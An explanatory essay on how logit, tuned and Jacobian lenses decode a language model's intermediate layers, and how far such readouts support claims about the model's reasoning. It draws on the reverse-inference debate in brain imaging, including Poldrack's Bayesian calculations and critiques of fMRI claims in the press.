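# Reverse inference from layer readouts: when decoded layers justify claims about how a language model reasons

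## How a model's intermediate layers are decoded into words

A large language model produces text one piece at a time and computes each piece in a series of steps called layers. Each layer passes long lists of numbers to the next. A few methods, called lenses, turn these numbers into words, which researchers use as evidence about how the model reasons.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8". Decoding the middle layers produced the word "spider", which appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. The model may have first identified the animal and then recalled how many legs it has, and Gurnee and colleagues also tested this idea by altering the numbers inside the model. The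 decoded word alone supports the idea only by reasoning backwards from an observed pattern to the mental operation that might have produced it. Brain-imaging researchers call this reverse inference and have argued about it for two decades. How strong this evidence is for a language model depends first on how a lens, the decoding method, transforms the model's internal numbers through a few matrix multiplications.

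### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its largest version represents each token of the input by a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes that vector through 48 layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update, partly from what it finds at earlier positions in the text, and adds the update on:

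$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector that layer $\ell$ receives and $F_\ell$ is the layer's update. The running total is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the product has one score, called a logit, per token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

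Because layers only ever add, the final scores have a simple form in terms of any earlier vector. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write them, in slightly different notation, as

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(h_k)\Big)$$

At an intermediate layer, the remaining layers have yet to contribute to the model's output. A lens replaces those layers with a simpler function, and the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens each use a different one.

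### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried the simplest substitute, which is nothing at all. Set the sum to zero and decode the intermediate vector as if it were the final one:

$$\mathrm{logit\ lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

A toy example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a user describes Mars without naming it and asks for the planet's colour. The answer is "red", and the unspoken intermediate step is "Mars". The residual stream has three dimensions, the vocabulary has four words, and the vector at some middle layer is $h = (1.4,\ 1.0,\ 0.2)$. A common form of normalisation divides a vector by its root mean square. The mean square here is $(1.96 + 1.00 + 0.04)/3 = 1$, so normalisation leaves $h$ unchanged.

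| Word | Row of $W_U$ | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| general | (2, 0, 0) | 2.8 | 65% |
| Mars | (0, 2, 0) | 2.0 | 29% |
| red | (0, 0, 2) | 0.4 | 6% |
| dog | (−1, −1, −1) | −2.6 | 0.3% |

The readout is the ranked list "general", "Mars", "red", "dog". It is meaningful only if the middle layers use the coordinates the same way the last layer does, an assumption that isn't visible in the formula. For example, the first row of $W_U$ counts the first coordinate toward the score for "general", which is correct at the last layer. If the middle layers use that coordinate for something else, "general" ranks first only by coincidence.

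The assumption held up surprisingly well on GPT-2. In nostalgebraist's plots, the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right general kind, and the last ones refined the prediction. After "model with 175", for instance, intermediate layers ranked "million" first, but the network's final prediction was a comma. The assumption is plausible because a network that adds updates to a running vector will tend to keep the same coordinates throughout, and a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. But, as nostalgebraist points out, a network could rotate the vector arbitrarily at every layer and still compute exactly the same output, and the lens would then return nonsense.

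Several models turned out to be closer to that case. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M, three families or sizes of model released after GPT-2. On the GPT-Neo version with 2.7 billion parameters, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M the top word was often just the input token, in more than half of the layers. They trace part of the trouble to drift: the statistics of the vectors at two layers differ more the further apart the layers are, so $W_U$ meets coordinates it does not fit. (The lens also favours some vocabulary items over others whatever the text.)

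The method is still in use, and for late layers it is reasonable. On a real version of the Mars prompt, Gurnee and colleagues got "Mars" and "red" from the upper layers of Sonnet 4.5 with the logit lens. Below layer 58 they got fragments such as "vah" and "valea", and also "general". (They renumber layers from 0 to 100, so that 58 means 58 per cent of the way through the network.)

### The tuned lens

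Belrose and colleagues proposed to repair the mismatch by learning a translation for each layer:

$$\mathrm{tuned\ lens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell))$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. With the model frozen, training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, over a large sample of ordinary text, until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, this lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens did, and its readouts changed more smoothly from layer to layer.

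The training target is a problem for anyone studying reasoning, because it favours the map that best predicts the output, whether or not that map preserves what the vector contains now. Suppose that in the toy case vectors with a large first coordinate usually go on to produce "red". Training might then yield an $A$ that swaps the first and third coordinates, with $b = 0$. The lens would decode $(0.2,\ 1.0,\ 1.4)$, and "red" would rank first with 65 per cent. The model's own vector would be unchanged, and the lens would have supplied the last step from a correlation in its training text.

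Gurnee and colleagues report that on the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, while "Mars" appeared only in some layers and at lower ranks. They then assembled six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output, and counted how often each lens placed that concept among its top words. The tuned lens did so less often than the other two. It recovered almost nothing on the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break, as expected of a method built to predict the next token. They chose the side-by-side examples to show this weakness, but the results from the six sets show it too.

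In roughly the first third of the network, the matrix $A_\ell$ was close to the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$. Because $b_\ell$ is the same vector for every prompt, an improvement that comes from it alone carries no information about the particular prompt.

The tuned lens is good for estimating how well a linear readout of a given layer can already predict the output, and it did this better than the two methods it was compared with at every depth. It is poor at finding intermediate steps. If a layer curve (a quantity such as the log-odds of two answers, followed through the layers) comes from a tuned lens and favours the final answer early, the lens may be causing that early preference.

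Even a better learned matrix would underrate some contributions. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that the tuned lens also gives a low score to a contribution that starts to favour the answer only after a later non-linear step, because the map from the layer to the output is still linear.

### The Jacobian lens

The most recent of the three methods dates from July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues replace the trained translation with a measured one:

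$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of slopes. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much coordinate $i$ of the final vector at position $t'$ changes, per unit of change, when coordinate $j$ of the layer's vector at position $t$ changes slightly. The table for a single prompt reflects both a general tendency to say some word and the way that prompt uses the concept. Averaging over many prompts is meant to keep only the general tendency. The standard version averages over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens, over the positions $t$ in each prompt, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin,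 2026) notes that the reference code sums over $t'$ instead of averaging, and excludes the first 16 positions because their statistics are atypical. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

In the toy case, suppose the measured slopes show that changing the first coordinate at this layer changes the second coordinate at the final layer, and vice versa. Then $J$ swaps the two, the lens decodes $(1.0,\ 1.4,\ 0.2)$, and "Mars" is the top word at 65 per cent. The three lenses have now given three different top words for the same vector.

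*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, gives roughly this explanation for why slopes do better than a fitted map. Regression predicts what the final layer usually looks like when the model is in a "basketball" context, including everything the later layers normally derive. The slope measures which words would become more likely if the vector had slightly more "basketball" in it. A nudge this small barely changes the non-linear steps, so the later layers can't derive anything new.

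I find no reason in the algebra for the two to differ as sharply as that suggests.

 Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if the vectors $h$ at a layer followed a Gaussian distribution, the average slope of a function $f$ would equal the slope of its best least-squares fit exactly:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

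The gap between the methods must therefore have other causes. Real vectors are not Gaussian. The final state also depends on the vectors at other positions, which the derivative holds fixed but a regression lets vary with $h$. The tuned lens targets only the next token, while $J_\ell$ also covers later ones.

Because the Jacobian lens counts effects on later positions, it can pick up concepts that a model retrieves before they are needed. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the word after "Jordan" is "plays", but a model may already have retrieved basketball at "Jordan" for use later in the sentence. But the Jacobian lens predicts the next token worse than the other two lenses through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a virtue, since the lens recovered the intermediate concepts most often on their six prompt sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest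 on two of them.

The lens is most useful between roughly the first third of the layers, where its readouts are noisy, and the last few, where they switch to the imminent next token. *U-Space* (2026) also reports the best readings from this middle range. The early noise could mean that the first layers hold nothing a model could put into words, or that the lens misreads them, and Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open. Yan and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in Qwen3-8B, where the error from replacing the remaining layers with an average slope was largest in the early layers and shrank towards the output. *U-Space* describes a newer variant, the "R-lens", that limits the build-up of errors in the slope calculation and gives cleaner readouts in earlier layers.

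The vocabulary also limits what the lens can show. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that the lens assigns each token one direction in the residual stream and scores the token by how far the vector points that way. A concept without a single-token name has no direction of its own, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words and "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". The readout is also a flat list, which can include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating how they relate, and claims about reasoning are usually about those relations.

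### When the expected word is missing

Near-zero logit-lens probabilities are not enough to show that a model has yet to settle on a token. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a given word and tracks the word's logit-lens probability through a 28-layer model. All curves lie near zero in layers 0 to 21, and the paper concludes that the model has not yet "decided" on any token. That may be right, but the logit lens often fails in early layers, and a near-zero probability can hide large changes in rank. A word that climbs from rank 40,000 to rank 50, for example, may still have almost no probability. nostalgebraist plotted ranks as well as top guesses, because an answer can be among the leading candidates before it comes first.

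There is direct evidence that models use information that a lens does not show. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 continue passages with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some record of the line length, yet number words were essentially absent from the Jacobian-lens readouts. When they asked for the length of a line in one such passage, the model answered "46", and number words appeared in the readouts at twenty positions. The count was available in both cases, but it was in a form that the lens could decode into words only when the model was asked for it.

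Much of the residual stream seems to be of this unnamed kind. By their estimate, the few lens words active at any one position account for no more than a tenth of the variance of the vectors. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) report a compatible result. They showed images to three vision-language models, asked whether a certain object was present, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal vectors. Probes trained on the full residual stream recovered almost everything about the scene, including the colours and number of objects nobody had asked about. The final scores for "Yes" and "No" contained mainly information relevant to the answer, such as how much noise had blurred the image. Tuned-lens scores for the same two words, followed across the layers, kept more than that but less than the full vectors. A probe shows only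 that information is available, and the model may never use it, but these results do show that a vector can hold a fact that its top words leave out.

A word's absence from the readout is stronger evidence when the same lens decodes that word at the same layers in comparable prompts. The line-length experiment meets that condition, but even there the word's absence shows only that any count the model had was not in a form the lens can decode into words.

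## Reverse inference in brain imaging and Poldrack's calculation

Brain-imaging researchers were drawing conclusions about mental operations from internal measurements long before anyone decoded the layers of a language model. Their main instrument is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen to give a coarse picture of where the brain is active during a task. A typical experiment compares two tasks and reports the regions that were more active in one of them. The psychologist Russell Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of one argument in the discussion sections of such papers. It has three steps:

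1. In this study, region Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when people were supposedly using mental process X.
3. So the activity in region Z shows that people doing task A were using process X.

Poldrack called this reverse inference because imaging studies usually reason in the other direction, from a process that the experimenter triggers to the regions that respond. Nearly every imaging paper, his own included, used it in passing to explain unexpected activity. In some papers, the main conclusion depended on it. De Quervain and colleagues (2004), for instance, scanned people who could punish a partner for defecting in an economic game. The dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, was active when the punishment was effective. Other studies had linked the striatum to reward, so the team concluded that punishing defectors is rewarding. Ferris and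 colleagues (2005) found more striatal activity in rats suckling their pups than in rats on cocaine, and concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

The argument is deductively invalid because it has the form "if X, then Z; Z; therefore X", a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Rain makes grass wet, but wet grass doesn't prove that it has rained, because a sprinkler could also have wet it. The argument would be valid if region Z were active only during process X, but brain regions are rarely that selective.

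An invalid argument can still provide evidence for its conclusion. Doctors reason from symptoms to diseases this way, and the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who called such reasoning abduction, thought it was essential to science. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, apply Peirce's scheme to reverse inference. A researcher observes an activation, notes that it would be expected if process X were at work, and concludes that there is reason to suspect process X. This is a much weaker claim than the "shows" of step 3. How much weaker depends on probabilities that Poldrack set out to estimate.

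### Bayes' theorem and the likelihood ratio

Let C be the mental process and R the observed pattern, here activity in a region. The probability that both occur equals P(C | R) × P(R), and it also equals P(R | C) × P(C). Setting these equal and dividing by P(R) gives Bayes' theorem:

$$P(C \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(R)}$$

The result on the left is the posterior, the probability of the process once the scan is in. P(C) is the prior, the probability of the process before anyone looks at the scan, given the task. P(R) is the base rate of the pattern, or how often it occurs whether or not the process does:

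$$P(R) = P(R \mid C)\,P(C) + P(R \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)$$

P(R | not C) is the false-positive rate, how often the pattern occurs when the process is absent. Dividing Bayes' theorem for C by the same theorem for "not C" cancels the base rate and leaves a simpler formula in odds:

$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

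The fraction just after the equals sign is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the scan should change the odds. For two fixed hypotheses, it equals the Bayes factor. Poldrack uses a convention from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

Poldrack illustrates the theorem with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days, 30 per cent of days are cloudy, and it never rains without clouds. The probability of rain on a cloudy day is then 0.2/0.3, or 67 per cent, even though the probability of clouds on a rainy day is 100 per cent.

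Step 2 of the argument supplies only P(R | C). Calzavarini and Cevolani quote an example from the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni that shows why this may not be enough to infer a cognitive process from brain activity. Suppose difficult working-memory tasks activate the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex 80 per cent of the time. This does not mean that someone with activity there is 80 per cent likely to be using working memory. If recognising emotions, feeling pain and many other things also activate the region about 80 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the scan does not change the odds that the person is using working memory.

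### The BrainMap calculation

Poldrack took his data from BrainMap, a database that in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He examined the inference that activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe, means a person is using language. He centred a cube 20 mm wide on a point in that area and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it.

| | Activated | Not activated | Total | Share activated |
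|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 166 | 703 | 869 | 0.191 |
| Not language | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 | 0.085 |

The last column gives P(R | C) = 0.191 and P(R | not C) = 0.085. Their ratio is about 2.3, which is weak evidence on Jeffreys's scale, even though this is one of the best-known pairings of a brain region with a mental function.

Poldrack converts this into a posterior using a prior of 0.5, or even odds that the task involves language. Activity in Broca's area raises the odds from 1 to 2.3, and the probability to 0.69. But only 869 of the 3,222 comparisons, or 27 per cent, concerned language. With that share as the prior, the posterior is 0.45, which matches the table, where 166 of the 365 comparisons that activated the region were about language. For a comparison drawn at random from BrainMap, guessing "language" from activity in Broca's area would therefore be wrong more often than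 right. With the same prior, a posterior of 0.9 would require a likelihood ratio of about 24.

The relevant prior is the probability that the particular task engages the process. Poldrack expects it to be fairly low in practice, because people mostly resort to reverse inference when the task does not manipulate the process directly. The 27 per cent share reflects what researchers chose to study, and 0.5 is a convenient illustration, so neither is a correct prior in general.

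Yarkoni and colleagues later built Neurosynth, a much larger database, by automatically extracting coordinates and terms from published papers. It also sets every prior to 0.5. This makes it easier to compare terms that differ greatly in frequency. Calzavarini and Cevolani report, for example, that "pain" occurs in 3.5 per cent of the studies and "memory" in 16 per cent. But the resulting posteriors are easy to misread. A likelihood ratio of 10 would raise a prior of 0.5 to 0.91, but would raise a prior of 0.035, the frequency of "pain", only to 0.27.

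Poldrack writes that the strength of a reverse inference depends above all on selectivity, and his description of selectivity in words differs from what he calculates. In words, it is the ratio of process-specific activation to the overall likelihood of activation across all tasks, which in symbols is most naturally P(R | C)/P(R). The Bayes factor has P(R | not C) underneath instead. For Broca's area the overall rate is 365/3,222, or 0.113, so the verbal version gives 1.69 where the Bayes factor is 2.26. With λ for the likelihood ratio, the two are related by

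$$\frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R)} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda\,P(C) + 1 - P(C)}$$

The two measures nearly agree when the process is rare, because almost all tasks are then tasks without it. As the process becomes more common, the verbal measure falls towards 1, because tasks involving the process account for more of the region's overall activity. The verbal measure can never exceed 1/P(C), which is 3.7 for language in BrainMap, even if no other kind of task activates the region. Multiplying it by the prior gives the posterior (1.69 × 0.27 = 0.45), but it depends on both how well the region separates language from everything else and what share of the database's studies involve language.

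The likelihood ratio avoids that problem, but it also depends on the database. The "not language" experiments cover everything from finger tapping to moral judgement, and if more of them used tasks that activate Broca's area, the false-positive rate would be higher and the ratio lower. The ratio also depends on how experiments are labelled. One labelled as a memory experiment may well have had people read words, in which case some of the 199 "false positives" involved language and the true ratio is higher than 2.3. Poldrack's main reservation was that categories as broad as "language" fit the mind poorly, and that strong reverse inferences would not be possible until researchers had a detailed list of mental processes.

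The size of the region matters as well. Poldrack repeated the search with four cubes around the same point. The posteriors below follow from his Bayes factors:

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from 0.5 | Posterior from 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

The smallest cube provides moderate evidence and the others weak evidence. When researchers write "Broca's area", they often mean a fold of the brain with about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so the values towards the bottom of the table probably apply to many published inferences. The smallest cube's 4.5 is somewhat uncertain because it rests on fewer activations. It may also be too high, because the cube's centre came from an earlier study that had found this point active when people processed the sounds and the meanings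 of words.

### Two ways to strengthen the inference

The odds formula has two factors, and Poldrack proposes a way to raise each. One is to use a more selective measure. Experimenters can't change how selective a region is, but they can estimate it and choose smaller regions. They can also look at sets of regions that work together, which may be more closely tied to a particular process than any one region is.

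The other remedy is to raise the prior, by choosing a task that very probably engages the process or by adding evidence from behaviour. His example is a study of moral judgement by Greene and colleagues (2001). They compared personal dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, with impersonal ones. They took differences in activity in three sets of brain regions as signs of differences in emotion. In personal dilemmas, people took longer to call the act appropriate than to call it inappropriate, while in impersonal dilemmas the reverse was true. Greene and colleagues interpreted the slow answers as a sign of emotional conflict, which fitted their interpretation of the scans.

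A higher prior makes the conclusion more probable without making the scan more informative. With a prior of 0.9, activity in Broca's area raises the probability of language processing only from 0.9 to 0.95. Reporting only the final figure can easily make the scan seem responsible for confidence that came mostly from the task.

Poldrack remarks that reverse inference from any observable measure, including behaviour, has the same limits. To infer emotional conflict from a slow answer, one needs to know how often people answer slowly for other reasons, such as an unfamiliar question or a long sentence. Two weak signs can together be fairly good evidence, but only if they don't share a source of error. If the response times also had a likelihood ratio of 2.3, and were independent of the scan both when the process is present and when it is absent, the combined ratio would be about 5. If the personal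 dilemmas were harder, and the difficulty both slowed the answers and activated the regions, the second measurement would add much less.

Poldrack still recommended reverse inference as a source of hypotheses for later experiments to test, but he advised caution when both the selectivity and the prior are low.

### Henson's forward inference

A companion article in the same issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* proposes a way to learn about the mind from scans without first knowing what each region does. Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, starts from two competing theories. The experimenter looks for a pair of conditions that differ in the presence of some mental process according to one theory but not according to its rival. If the two conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, the result favours the theory that predicted a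 difference in process. (Other neuroscientists use "forward inference" more loosely, for any reasoning from a process to the activity it should produce.)

Henson's example concerns how people recognise words they have seen before. In a common test, they answer "Remember" if they recall some detail of seeing the word and "Know" if it is merely familiar. According to single-process theories, the two answers differ only in the strength of the memory. According to dual-process theories, recollection and familiarity are separate kinds of memory. Behavioural experiments had not settled the matter. When Henson and colleagues scanned people during the test in 1999, a region in the posterior cingulate was more active for "Remember" than for "Know", and a region in the right frontal lobe showed the opposite pattern. A difference in memory strength alone does not easily explain both results.

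To call a difference between conditions qualitative, Henson requires a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of the condition differs reliably between two regions. It isn't enough that one region passes a statistical threshold in one condition and a different region passes it in the other, since a region can be active and still miss the threshold. A single process could produce an interaction by exciting one region and suppressing the other, so Henson also requires that both regions move in the same direction relative to a baseline in at least one condition. In the memory experiment, the baseline was new words that people correctly rejected, and both regions were more active than they were for those words.

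This design doesn't require selective regions. Henson doesn't need to know what the posterior cingulate does or which other tasks activate it, but he must assume that a single process doesn't use different regions in different conditions of the same experiment. In Bayesian terms, he compares how well two stated theories predict the data, so he doesn't have to estimate a false-positive rate over every task that people might do in a scanner.

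The conclusion holds only against the theories being compared. Henson and colleagues suspected that the right frontal activity was related to double-checking doubtful answers, so in a second experiment they asked people how confident they were. The region was most active for low-confidence answers, whether people had judged the word old or new. The posterior cingulate was again most active for confident "old" answers. The two regions still behaved differently, but a single-process theorist could now explain this by proposing that memory strength varies along one scale and that borderline cases trigger extra checking. The scans had counted against the original single-process theory, but not against this revised version.

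Henson doesn't think forward inference can replace reverse inference. Researchers have to assume that the same activity reflects the same process even to say that a second experiment has replicated the pattern of the first. Without reverse inference, it would also be hard to connect a process in memory research with one in, say, attention research.

### The iPhone claim

*You Love Your iPhone. Literally* (Lindstrom, 2011), a *New York Times* opinion piece by a branding consultant, makes the three-step argument in an especially simple form. Lindstrom describes an fMRI experiment in which eight men and eight women aged 18 to 25 were exposed to the sound and the video of a ringing, vibrating iPhone. He reports a "flurry of activation" in the insular cortex, or insula, which he says is associated with love and compassion. He concludes that the subjects "loved their iPhones" and weren't addicted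 to them.

Forty-five neuroscientists, including Poldrack, protested in a letter to the newspaper. The longer version that Poldrack posted online, *NYT Letter to the Editor* (2011), objects that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies, and that studies of decision making link it more often to negative than to positive emotions. The signatories wrote that activity there could reflect any of several mental processes.

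The figure of one third already limits what the scan could establish. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by P(R | C)/P(R), and P(R | C) cannot be more than 1. With a base rate of one third, then, activity in the insula can at most triple the probability of love. If one had thought it 5 per cent likely that the subjects loved their phones, the scan could raise that to 15 per cent, and only if love activated the insula every time. Even that is doubtful. Yarkoni (2011), in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, quotes Poldrack's observation that the well-known studies of romantic love by Helen Fisher and colleagues found activity in reward areas and none in the insula. (The base rate, too, depends on the size of the region. In the slides for a later talk, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack gives up to 20 per cent for single points in the insula, which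 would allow a fivefold increase.)

A base rate taken from all published studies may also make Lindstrom's evidence look stronger than it is, because his subjects were watching or hearing something that demands attention. Yarkoni argues that the front part of the insula responds when people attend to anything salient, and would be surprised if any picture or sound in a scanner failed to activate it. If so, P(R | not C) for this task is close to 1, and so is the likelihood ratio. A ringing phone gets people's attention whether they love it or not. The experiment, as Lindstrom describes it, did not compare the phone with another phone or another sudden noise, which might have distinguished love from attention.

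In a comment on Poldrack's blog post *Signers of letter to the editor of the New York Times* (2011), Lindstrom replied that the company running the scans had used standardised methods and that its results were completely reproducible. Reproducibility is irrelevant here, because a region that responds to every loud noise will also do so reproducibly. Another commenter, Jared Van Snellenberg, argued that pictures of people's mothers and pictures of President Obama would both activate the fusiform gyrus, a region involved in recognising faces, so Lindstrom's reasoning would imply that people think Obama is their mother.

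The newspaper had printed a similar piece in November 2007 about voters' reactions to presidential candidates. The piece cited activity in the insula as evidence that people who disliked John Edwards felt disgust.

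## Defences of reverse inference and what they require

Few neuroscientists would defend the inferences about iPhones and John Edwards, but Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, regretted that the phrase "reverse inference fallacy" had begun to spread through peer reviews, and pointed out that he had never called the practice wholly fallacious. Around the same time, several philosophers and neuroscientists tried to repair the argument. Some narrowed the range of tasks over which a researcher counts false positives, others replaced "not C" with a named rival process, and others replaced the single brain region with a larger pattern. Each repair works in principle, but requires the researcher to know something that imaging studies often do not establish.

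### Selectivity within a single task

Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, proposed to calculate selectivity within the task at hand instead of across every kind of experiment in a database. With T for the task, the odds formula becomes

$$\frac{P(C \mid R, T)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R, T)} = \frac{P(R \mid C, T)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C, T)} \times \frac{P(C \mid T)}{P(\text{not } C \mid T)}$$

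Poldrack had already made the prior depend on the task. Hutzler makes the likelihood ratio depend on it too, which can make a large difference. Suppose a region responds in 60 per cent of experiments that involve some process and in 20 per cent of those that don't, a ratio of 3. Suppose also that most of the responses without the process come from experiments with music or pain, and that in silent reading tasks the region responds only 4 per cent of the time when the process is absent. If the 60 per cent still holds for silent reading, the ratio there is 15. Starting from even odds, a response then raises the probability that the process is involved to 0.94, whereas a ratio of 3 would raise it to 0.75.

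Klein, in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, turns the same idea into a deductive argument. His example is a patch of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, which is more active when people look at words than when they look at checkerboards. One team therefore assigned it the function of identifying the visual forms of words. But the patch also responds when people name pictures, name colours or read braille. Klein would restrict the claim to a context:

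1. In reading, this region identifies the visual forms of words.
2. The region is active in the present task.
3. The present task is a kind of reading.
4. So the region is now identifying the visual forms of words.

This argument is valid, unlike the one Poldrack criticised, because its first premise rules out every other function the region might have in that context. Anyone who doubts the conclusion must therefore doubt at least one premise.

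The third premise is hard to establish because researchers disagree about which tasks belong together. Klein describes two teams that compared brain activity while people looked at faces and at houses. Kanwisher and colleagues treated recognising faces as a separate task, and took the difference in activity as evidence of a specialised module for faces. Ishai and colleagues treated both tasks as versions of one recognition process, and took the difference to reflect only how heavily each kind of picture used that process. More scans of the same kind would not have resolved this disagreement.

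Poldrack accepts Hutzler's analysis but objects that it covers very few real cases. He writes that researchers rarely draw reverse inferences from earlier data on the same task, and almost always draw them in areas where they don't know what to expect. Where the method does apply, it also needs experiments on that task both with and without the process, and evidence other than the scan to show whether the process occurred. In *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, Poldrack and Yarkoni (2015) allow claims such as "given a reading task, this pattern implies that the person is decoding letters", which they call "much more circumscribed".

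Nor does a narrower context always help. For Lindstrom's ringing phone, it would probably lower the ratio.

### Comparing two named processes

The philosopher Edouard Machery (2014) proposes doing without the posterior. As Calzavarini and Cevolani summarise his view, reverse inference should be "likelihoodist". The researcher asks only which of two specific processes, C₁ or C₂, makes the observed activity R more probable, and answers with the ratio P(R | C₁)/P(R | C₂). This requires no prior and, as in Henson's forward inference, no false-positive rate covering all possible tasks. Activity in a region that takes part in dozens of processes can still distinguish these two if the region usually responds to one and seldom to the other.

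The difficulty arises when the person is doing something other than C₁ or C₂. In the invented case below, the pattern is six times as probable under C₁ as under C₂, but a third process that nobody has thought of produces it more often than either. The table assumes that exactly one of the three is occurring.

| Process | Prior | Chance of the pattern | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 10% | 60% | 8% |
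| C₂ | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Unconsidered process | 80% | 90% | 91% |

The comparison favours C₁ over C₂ by six to one, yet the scan has made C₁ less probable than before. A likelihoodist can accept this, because C₁ still explains the activity better than C₂. But it would be a mistake to conclude from this that C₁ took place.

So the method suits a dispute between two theories that together cover the serious possibilities, and Henson's forward inference has the same limit. The method is much less suited to explaining an unexpected activation in a discussion section, where the candidate explanations are usually whichever ones came to mind.

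### Networks and trained classifiers

Other proposals keep Poldrack's formula but aim to improve R. Calzavarini and Cevolani credit Klein, as well as Glymour and Hanson (2016), with suggesting that researchers reason from networks of regions instead of single ones. Combining regions could narrow down the task. For example, if one region is active in reading and music, and another in reading and arithmetic, neither alone identifies reading, but activity in both does.

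Some evidence suggests that real networks behave this way. Klein describes an analysis by Lenartowicz and colleagues (2010), who collected published activations for four supposed components of cognitive control: response selection, response inhibition, working memory and task switching. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to assign patterns to categories, to tell the components apart two at a time. It did fairly well for most of them, even though their patterns overlapped so much that no component had a region to itself. But this result isn't guaranteed, because a network can also serve several functions.

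Classifiers can learn from individual scans too. A researcher scans people doing known tasks, the classifier learns how much weight to give the activity at each of thousands of points, and the researcher then tests it on new people. Poldrack and Yarkoni report that one such classifier was right more than 80 per cent of the time about which of eight tasks a new person was doing, where guessing would be right about one time in eight. With 26 task comparisons, another classifier was right more than half the time. Del Pinal and Nathan, in *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience*, treat inference from the location of activity as one of two main kinds. Nathan and Del Pinal (2017) argue that decoding whole patterns can avoid many of the problems of reasoning from locations.

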